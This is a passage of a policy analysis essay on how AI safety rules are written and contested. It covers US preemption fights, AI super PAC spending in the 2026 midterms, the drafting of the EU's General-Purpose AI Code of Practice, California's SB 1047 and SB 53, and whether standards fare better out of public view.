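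Navigator's question about whom people trust to regulate AI is the closest thing to a poll on standards. Given three choices, 48 per cent picked independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry, 33 per cent a new federal agency, and 21 per cent AI companies. Many people seem content to leave the details to specialists, as long as the specialists don't work for the companies concerned. The dispute over JTC 21's membership shows that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

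### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so American states have written most of them. Many AI companies would prefer a single national rule, and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to use federal law to override state regulation of AI, which is called preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their own powers, and senators tend to listen to them. The opponents were also defending the status quo, which is usually easier in Washington than changing it. These reasons explain the vote better than a public revolt does, since five months later only 7 per cent of Americans put AI among their top five issues.

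Republicans in Congress were circulating a new preemption proposal by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. It did not pass, and in December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia then campaigned against AI money and "tech oligarchs", and won his race for the state Senate.

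The most serious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have faced an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

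The headlines are a small example of which parts of a bill get noticed. Tech Times, Roll Call and Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, all led with the freeze on state laws. None mentioned the audits in the headline, although the audits may matter more for the safety of the most capable systems. The audits raise questions such as what the auditor would test and how bad a result would have to be before the company had to act. Three headlines are too few to generalize from, but these outlets' readers follow policy or technology, and a general newspaper would be even less likely to lead with the audit procedure.

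By September 2026, dozens of AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The dispute over state AI laws continued at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC was arguing that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). EPIC had contested every federal move in the dispute since December 2025. If it is right, AI companies would need an act of Congress to override those laws, so they have reason to care who is elected.

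### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs did most of the early election spending on AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies or their executives helped fund both networks, so the divide is not simply between the industry and its critics.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
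| **Large donors** | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a related non-profit |
| **Bores's primary** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The two opposing networks both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. They differ most over preemption, which few voters are likely to have considered.

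Estimates of total spending vary by tracker. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage reports $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from groups favouring the industry. By Gage's count, the industry's side was outspent, which is unusual in a regulatory fight. A company that wants rules for its own reasons can pay for a campaign that the public would never have organised to fund.

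The largest contest was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear victory for the network. An AI policy advocate quoted by Axios thought it significant that the network didn't celebrate. The $8 million spent against Bores might still make legislators elsewhere hesitate to sponsor similar laws, an effect that election results wouldn't show.

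In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The groups that campaigned openly for AI regulation did much better. All six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed lost, according to Gage, and so did all five Guardrails Alliance opposed.

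These scores need some discounting on both sides because Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans lost, whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or Public First. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran ads against Republicans, so it would have scored well even if nobody had noticed its message. Guardrails Alliance attacked politicians from both parties, so its record is a little harder to attribute to the national swing, but five races is a very small sample.

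Win rates can also mislead when they include easy races. Fairshake, the main super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of such a fund's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it. If so, visible defeats may harm the AI industry more than the loss of the seats themselves, because legislators who no longer expect to lose an election over a safety bill have less reason to avoid supporting one.

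Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterm results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. Hiscott and Hendrycks call the effect on Congress unclear, even though they work on AI safety and might have liked to claim the victory. Their reading is the safer one. To show that AI changed how people voted, a researcher would need to compare similar districts with and without a data centre dispute, or with and without the ads, and check whether the swing differed.

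Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million through their super PACs in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since only 12 per cent of Americans want less regulation. Public First held the popular position but also talked mostly about other things, presumably because its strategists believed that voters agreed with them about AI but would choose a candidate on another issue. The newer groups campaigned on AI in October, when its share in Navigator's survey had reached 21 per cent, and their success may persuade others to do the same in 2028.

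Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this could lead to a federal AI standard. Campaign ads may help decide whether Congress passes one, but someone will still have to specify what the companies must test.

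## How safety rules for the most capable AI models have been written

The European Union and California have set rules for what developers of the most capable AI models must test and report. Both drew on safety policies that several leading companies had already published. In a typical policy, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests each new model and promises extra protections for any model that crosses the threshold. These promises were voluntary, so a company could relax a threshold whenever it became inconvenient.

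### A code written by independent experts

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this class. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act leaves the method to a code of practice, much as it leaves the details for high-risk systems to JTC 21.

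Companies' employees can draft JTC 21's standards, but they could not write the code. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write it, partly because they had no financial interest in the result, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine who wrote the chapter on safety and security, which covers systemic risk. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the chapter, says that another of the nine, Nitarshan Rajkumar, co-founded the British government's AI safety institute.

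Many more people took part in writing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice than in JTC 21. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the number at nearly 1,000. The AI Office received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. But participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, under four weeks (over Christmas) on the second, and less than three on the third. A company with a large policy team could meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one person working on the subject.

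### The companies' separate workshops

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving privileged access to the companies that build the models. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. More than 1,000 stakeholders asked to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Only the companies that build the models, about thirty of them, could attend a series of workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of these companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

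The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand on a platform where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, though they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

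Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints could be true, since the companies were a small minority in the meetings but had better access outside them. There are good reasons to question companies separately, since only they know how their unreleased models behave, and they may not discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors' critics. Those reasons don't explain why the other groups had to wait until the end for a workshop, or why, according to the investigation's sources, they never received the promised minutes of the companies' meetings.

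The Commission had not replied to the two groups' questions when they published. The chairs had openly listed the workshops in their drafts as a feature of the process. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe the text as the product of feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They defend the result more than they address unequal access.

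The companies also had leverage because signing the code is voluntary, and a code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters therefore had to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Near the end of the drafting, members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament about late changes, although most model providers had reportedly seen the final text (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

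### What changed between the drafts

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. The final version, from July 2025, is stricter than the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in some places and looser in others.

| | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale illegal discrimination** | One of five risks that every company must assess | Not among the four mandatory risks; one of many examples to draw on when looking for others |
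| **Performance indicators** | Dozens, some with numerical targets | None |
| **Risk levels** | Set by each company, on a comparable scale where possible | Set by each company |
| **Whistleblowers** | Reporting channels and protection from retaliation | Not retaliating is one example of a healthy "risk culture" |
| **Reporting a serious incident** | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
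| **Keeping incident records** | At least 12 months | At least five years |

The four remaining mandatory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The drafts' treatment of discrimination is the best evidence for the campaigners' case. Google and Microsoft each asked the EU's member states, in identical words, to make discrimination optional, and the third draft did so. The matching text proves that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but not that they persuaded the chairs. The chairs may have decided that discrimination didn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, since a fairly crude model can also discriminate. But they had read that definition before they put discrimination on the mandatory list. Their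 published explanations don't settle whether the companies or the definition changed their minds.

The loss of the performance indicators was less serious than it sounds, because several measured paperwork. One was the percentage of the company's commitments with a written procedure, which had a target of 100 per cent. Others would have been useful to outsiders, including one that would have given independent testers access to a released model within 30 days of asking.

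The dispute over outside testing ended in a compromise. The chairs explained in the second draft that companies feared that required outside testing would amount to prior approval, while other participants wanted compulsory testing before release. Under the final text, a company must have independent experts test a new model unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one the company has already assessed. The second is for a company that searches for qualified testers, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. A company whose model is more capable than any before it can't use the first exception, but it could use the second if few testers have the expertise. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

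The third draft set a minimum security level from a scale published by the research organisation RAND. The final text lets each company define its own security goal, but the goal must include protection against attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. CCIA, a technology industry association, called the final code overly prescriptive, so the industry evidently didn't get everything it wanted.

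The claim that lobbying weakened the code fits the parts on discrimination and whistleblowers much better than the parts on testing and incidents, which became more precise in later drafts.

### Signing and enforcement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral committed to signing the code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, a chronology of the drafting. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show in its own way that it does. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they keep to the code, according to its *General FAQ*. Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice compliance tools published* reports that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith.

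That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, and employees can report violations through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chairs had asked for such a channel, and it partly makes up for the whistleblower protections the code lost.

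Four months of enforcement is too little to judge by. Much will depend on the AI Office's staff, who will have to understand the companies' long, technical reports well enough to disagree with them. The chairs recommended in 2025 that the office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI, because officials were always busy with urgent deadlines.

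### California's loud failure

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was much more controversial. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to cover models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the definition of covered models.

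OpenAI, Google, Meta, prominent investors and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Bengio supported it, along with his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill did not take into account whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

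Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and Cuéllar had earlier studied angry comment letters to agencies. In their report, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about their models' risks and report accidents, and they stressed independent evaluation.

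### The quieter law that followed

Wiener used the report as the basis for Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025)). The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

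The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on releasing a dangerous model** | Yes | No | No |
| **Outside audits** | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
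| **Revenue that triggers the main duties** | None; based on the cost of the model | $100 million | $500 million |
| **Who updates the definitions** | A new state board | The Attorney General | The legislature, after advice from a state department |

Some of the smaller cuts could matter a great deal. One removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside experts whom companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. The final version also counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal gang copied a company's most dangerous model in March and used it to injure people in June, the EU code would require the company to report the theft within five days of learning about it, while this part of California's law wouldn't require a report until June.

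Legislators removed the audits, although the expert report's emphasis on independent evaluation favoured keeping them. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the report cautioned against deciding whom to regulate by company size, since a small firm can build a dangerous model. Three business associations quoted that warning in their objections to the bill. They wanted the law to cover smaller companies too, which would have been more consistent but would also have created more opponents.

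Anthropic supported SB 53, as did unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups. The registered opponents were all business associations, such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and no leading AI developer joined them under its own name. Some developers may still have objected, since a company can leave objections to an association it helps fund.

### Why the second bill succeeded

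SB 53 drew less public attention than SB 1047 and was also weaker, so simply comparing the two bills can't show which difference got SB 53 signed. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models and ignored where people use them, also apply to SB 53. The main change was a lighter burden on developers, who no longer faced a ban, an auditor or a new regulator. That lighter burden explains the signature better than the reduced attention does.

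Timing also helped. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted down a freeze on state AI laws, and Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while Congress failed to act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom had also promised in the veto message that California would not wait for a catastrophe, and the governor's office had commissioned the report on which SB 53 was based, so rejecting the bill would have been awkward.

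Low public attention may explain why the bill could be narrowed so much. The Assembly committee had approved it by 10 votes to 0 while it still included audits. The last large set of amendments is dated 5 September, six days before the committee's hearing on them, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions. That left little time to rally the public around an audit clause. Even a louder campaign might not have saved the clause, because the governor could have vetoed the stronger bill.

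Culpepper claims that business power falls as an issue becomes more salient to the average voter. Business defeated SB 1047, the more prominent of the two bills, and accepted the other. The fight over SB 1047 was intense among technologists, investors and celebrities, but even at the end of 2025 few Americans ranked AI among their top issues. The bill's defeat is therefore probably consistent with Culpepper's claim, because the issue was prominent among insiders but still unimportant to most voters. A governor in that position hears from many powerful people and risks few votes by siding with either group. Weekly counts of general newspaper stories about each bill would help to test this explanation.

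### When company policies become law

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. The EU code has the same basic design, in which a company writes a framework, sets thresholds, tests its models and reports the results.

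Supplying the template for a law can influence policy while leaving few traces in lobbying records. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how industry influenced American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before work on the EU code began. Experts named agenda-setting, which includes establishing the default standards and measurements that officials then adopt, in 15 of the interviews. They named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

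These numbers reflect the interviewees' perceptions and do not measure influence directly. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though a majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to codify what they already did, because they would avoid new costs and their competitors would have to adopt the same practices.

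A law that requires nothing new can still make a difference. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete. The law makes such cuts harder to hide, because a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The company also may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

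A weakness of California's law is that it sets no minimum standard for a framework. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards. For example, one company might promise extra protections once a model answers 60 per cent of questions on a weapons test correctly, while another promises only to take "reasonable steps". If each releases a model that scores 70 per cent without adding protections, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. The first could have avoided the violation by raising its threshold to 80 per cent beforehand and publishing a reason. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to keep their promises vague.

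The EU code is stricter on this point. A signatory must show the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable. The company still chooses the thresholds, but they must be measurable, and officials see the framework without redactions. The EU can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

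The companies still influence what counts as good practice under the code, which defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. The chairs expected only about 5 to 15 such providers. The American toxic air rules also relied on industry practice, but a regulator could measure emissions to see which plants were cleanest. No comparable measurement exists for the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon, so the regulator has to rely more on the companies' opinions of one another's methods.

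The chairs did leave a way around this by requiring companies, for many tasks including the tests themselves, to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If a university group publishes a better test for dangerous abilities, the AI Office could insist on it before most companies have adopted it. But someone outside the companies has to pay for that research, and the office has to be willing to argue with them.

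None of this proves regulatory capture. The companies' early policies may have been sensible, and lawmakers had few other models to copy. Companies can also obey a rule based on existing practice from the first day. But such a rule will not cover any danger the companies overlooked, and will do little about the ones they thought too expensive to prevent.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some duties starting later (National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026)). Better evidence should start to become available in 2027. From January of that year, the state's emergency office must report to the legislature annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and another department must advise whether the law still covers the right companies. The incident reports will be anonymous and combine figures from all companies, so voters will learn roughly what went wrong but not which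 developer was responsible. If the federal government sets standards that are at least as strict as SB 53, the emergency office may let companies follow those instead.

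## Whether AI safety standards fare better in quiet or in public

California's SB 53 lost its audits, and the EU's code of practice lost most of its whistleblower protections, while mainly specialists were watching. A pessimist would expect the same to happen to most AI safety standards, meaning the technical standards and official codes that set out how developers must test for, limit or report serious risks. The argument has four premises:

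1. AI safety standards are technical, and lawmakers delegate them to specialists.
2. The public overlooks the delegated details, even when it cares about AI.
3. Inattention favours the firms that the standards regulate.
4. Those firms want weaker standards than the public does.

If all four are true, quiet standard-setting will usually produce weaker standards than the public wants. The evidence for delegation and inattention is good, but it is more mixed on how much firms gain and what they want.

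### How technical the standards are

Lawmakers delegate AI safety standards to committees, but the committees don't always end up writing them. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article on the legal website Just Security, argues that companies write the standards by default when official ones are late. A firm that must obey a law without a standard has to decide for itself how many errors are acceptable and what counts as proper human review. It records those decisions in internal documents, and a court hearing a later complaint may rely on them because it has little else to compare the system with.

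American hiring law already works this way. The Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, and guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 explain how to measure those disparities. The agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, so employers that screen applicants with AI now decide for themselves what the guidelines leave open.

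Calling AI standards "technical" is harder to defend, because they can depend on judgments about fairness that engineers can't settle by calculation. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer may be discriminating if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Software that invites 50 of every 100 men to interview passes if it invites 41 of every 100 women (82 per cent) and fails if it invites 39 (78 per cent). One of the 50 experts on AI standards whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

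The pessimist's case is stronger when people assume that a document contains only engineering, because they will ignore choices they might have had an opinion on. That premise is weaker for rules that fit in a sentence. Legislators themselves wrote one such rule, SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

### Whether anyone notices the details

AI rose quickly in American polls in 2026, but the polls asked about AI in general. The best counterexample to the claim that technical regulation draws little public attention comes from Canada. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced there in 2022, regulated "high-impact" systems but left most of the rules for a government department to write later. Just Security reports sustained criticism from companies, unions, civil society and academics, who complained that they couldn't evaluate a law before its main rules existed.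 The bill died in 2025. The immediate cause was the suspension of Parliament that January, so the critics may have only delayed the bill.

Delegation can therefore attract attention while a bill is pending. But the Canadian critics were mostly organised groups, and they were objecting to the details the bill left undecided. Once a law has passed and a committee is working out the details over several years, opponents have less to rally against.

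### How much firms gain

Culpepper's theory and the American studies of comments suggest that firms do better when few people are watching. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees describe a similar advantage for firms in international AI standards. One contrasted well-paid Big Tech experts "spending 80 hours a week in standardisation" with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, so a newcomer could spend most of a project learning the procedure.

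In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on political strategy, Anton Leicht objects that "this is not a situation where scrappy NGOs fight big tobacco", because supporters of AI regulation have well-funded organisations, good policy ideas and access to reasonable politicians. His description is fair for Washington, and by one count groups favouring regulation outspent the industry's side in the 2026 elections. But Anthropic supplied some of that money, and election spending doesn't give anyone a seat on the committees that draft standards.

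Some safety organisations do have the relevant expertise. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that AI developers have begun to use non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. These groups know enough to challenge a company's engineers, but they need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The objection is strongest for the EU's code, which independent experts wrote, and weaker for JTC 21, where public-interest groups rely on modest EU grants.

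Firms also disagree with one another. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a defence of private standards, points out that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications have different interests. For example, a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model would like the model's developer to do the expensive testing for bias, while the developer would rather leave it to the software company. This disagreement protects job applicants if it exposes a bad argument, but not if both companies agree to a cheap test.

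Some large AI developers take little part in the traditional standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI was largely absent from them, because it has no history of working with them and doesn't need common AI standards to make its products function. That absence leaves it little chance to dominate their committees. However, companies like OpenAI take part in faster-moving groups that write similar documents, so they may still influence standards despite their absence from ISO.

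### What firms want

AI companies sometimes ask for rules, which seems to count against the pessimist's view. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Jack Clark, who works there, co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, which proposes requiring developers to buy oversight from licensed regulators. Companies that ask for rules may believe they are necessary, and may also want competitors to bear costs that they already bear themselves.

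Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large firm may try to use a standard to raise smaller rivals' costs. If a standard requires $5 million of testing, that is 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half for one with $10 million. A large firm can therefore profit from a strict standard, so strictness alone doesn't show that the public's interests prevailed.

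Leading AI developers have mostly accepted duties to publish safety policies and report incidents, which resemble what they already do. The hardest fights have been over compulsory audits, bans on releasing dangerous models, and other duties that give outsiders power over a product, which matter most when the developer's own judgment is wrong.

It is also hard to say what the public wants. Two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but a committee can't learn from that how many weeks an outside tester should have or how many failures should stop a release. A stricter rule isn't always safer, and people might reject a popular rule if they knew its side effects.

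### The case for settling safety rules early

Leicht thinks those side effects are a good reason to keep rules for the most capable models out of public campaigns. He thinks that once an aspect of AI gets a lot of public attention, policy on it depends on the national mood instead of the merits, so the fate of a safety bill could depend on inflation. AI's effects are diffuse and hard to trace, so voters will blame it for unemployment whatever its cause, and politicians will use it to make arguments they were already making about big business or culture.

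He accepts that some policies need public support, such as large-scale redistribution if AI displaces many workers. Public attention is also effective at blocking policies. The campaign against a federal freeze on state AI laws united Nashville artists with people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, because they only had to agree on opposing the freeze. They have found it much harder to agree on what should replace it.

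Leicht counts safety rules for the most capable models among the policies that may be worse than no policy if they are slightly wrong. A heavy-handed rule on releasing models, for instance, could lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He wants industry and the more technocratic supporters of regulation to compromise before the issue becomes prominent, and he suggests that both sides use their political spending to encourage politicians to talk about something else.

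One objection to setting standards quietly is that it keeps the public out of an important decision. Leicht is sympathetic to this, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge them on the result. He would give them a quiet period until at least the next presidential election, which he describes as buying time, not preventing democratic participation.

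This argument supports letting legislators work without constant public pressure, as they do on most issues, but it does little to justify spending money to keep politicians from taking up a subject, which comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. Voters also need a record they can judge, and California's anonymous incident reports won't help them see whether a compromise let one reckless developer off lightly. And a dangerous model that a company releases during the quiet period may be impossible to recall.

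An early compromise also needs terms that both sides will accept. The Great American AI Act, which traded audits for a freeze on state laws, resembled the sort of bargain Leicht wants, but House Democrats rejected it at once. Public attention to AI then grew through the autumn, so the time for a quiet settlement in the United States may already be running out.

### The case for public pressure

Campaigners who try to draw public attention to AI believe that companies will concede little until the public makes it harmful for them to refuse. Leicht considers their approach rational when industry seems to oppose every compromise. The industry-backed campaign against Alex Bores suggests that industry is not generally willing to bargain. Older cases, such as the American food laws that passed only after *The Jungle* was published, also support the campaigners' view.

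The dispute has sharpened over a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two leading figures on the American left. Leicht links the bill to their support for pausing AI development and calls it "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He thinks it has almost no chance of passing, and reports that even sympathisers now defend it mainly as a way to "send a message". Leicht opposes the bill, so his account is weak evidence of its sponsors' aims.

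Sending a message can be a sensible aim, though. Calling for a pause makes compulsory audits look moderate, and a company that fears a pause may accept audits. Leicht himself says Sanders has widened the range of ideas politicians will discuss. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI at present. The danger is that voters come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, which would make its prospects depend on how they feel about democratic socialism.

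Both sides could cite California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it because a stricter measure was heading for the ballot, which supports the campaigners. But they negotiated a text they could amend, which is closer to what Leicht recommends.

### Bargaining under the threat of attention

The privacy law suggests a mixed view, in which officials and companies bargain quietly but the companies fear the consequences of refusing. Leicht accepts a version of this when he recommends using the prospect of populism to force a compromise. Suppose a compromise on outside testing would cost a developer $50 million and a strict rule won in a public fight $500 million. Suppose also that safety campaigners value the compromise at 40 points and the strict rule at 100.

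| Chance that a public fight produces the strict rule | Developer's expected cost if it refuses the compromise | Campaigners' expected gain if they refuse it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | 5 points | The developer refuses |
| 20% | $100 million | 20 points | Both accept |
| 50% | $250 million | 50 points | The campaigners refuse |

*(Invented figures.)*

A deal is possible when the campaigners' chance of winning is between 10 and 40 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the developer has too little to fear, and above 40 per cent, the campaigners would rather fight. If Leicht is right that popular rules are imprecise, the strict rule may be worth only 50 points to the campaigners. They should then accept the compromise unless their chance of winning is above 80 per cent.

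The developer could instead spend money on election advertising. If $20 million of advertising reduced the chance from 20 to 5 per cent, the developer would expect to pay $45 million in total, less than the compromise costs. That possibility is the campaigners' best reason to keep building public support while they negotiate.

There is some evidence that the threat of regulation changes how companies behave. Mueller and Yoo cite a 2000 article by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, which found that American firms cut toxic releases more where the threat was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups. No comparable study exists for AI companies. Public pressure is also harder to apply to a standard than to a law. A company may fear that voters will demand a new statute, but it has little reason to fear a campaign about one clause of a draft that nobody outside the committee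 has read.

### Leaving standards to private bodies

Mueller and Yoo think private standards bodies can manage without much more public control. They compare these bodies with real governments, since neither matches an ideal regulator. Large firms also dominate comments on agency rules and follow bills in all fifty American states, so moving a question to a government doesn't remove their advantage. The argument challenges the premise that inattention favours firms, but it mostly shows that firms have an advantage in government too.

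Mueller and Yoo's more direct answer is that firms have reasons to behave well. Ordinary liability and discrimination laws already cover AI, and a court may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. If companies left an inclusive standards body for a more lenient one, they expect an "immense public backlash". That assumes people would notice, but newspapers ignored most of the American rules on toxic air, even though a government agency with public files issued them.

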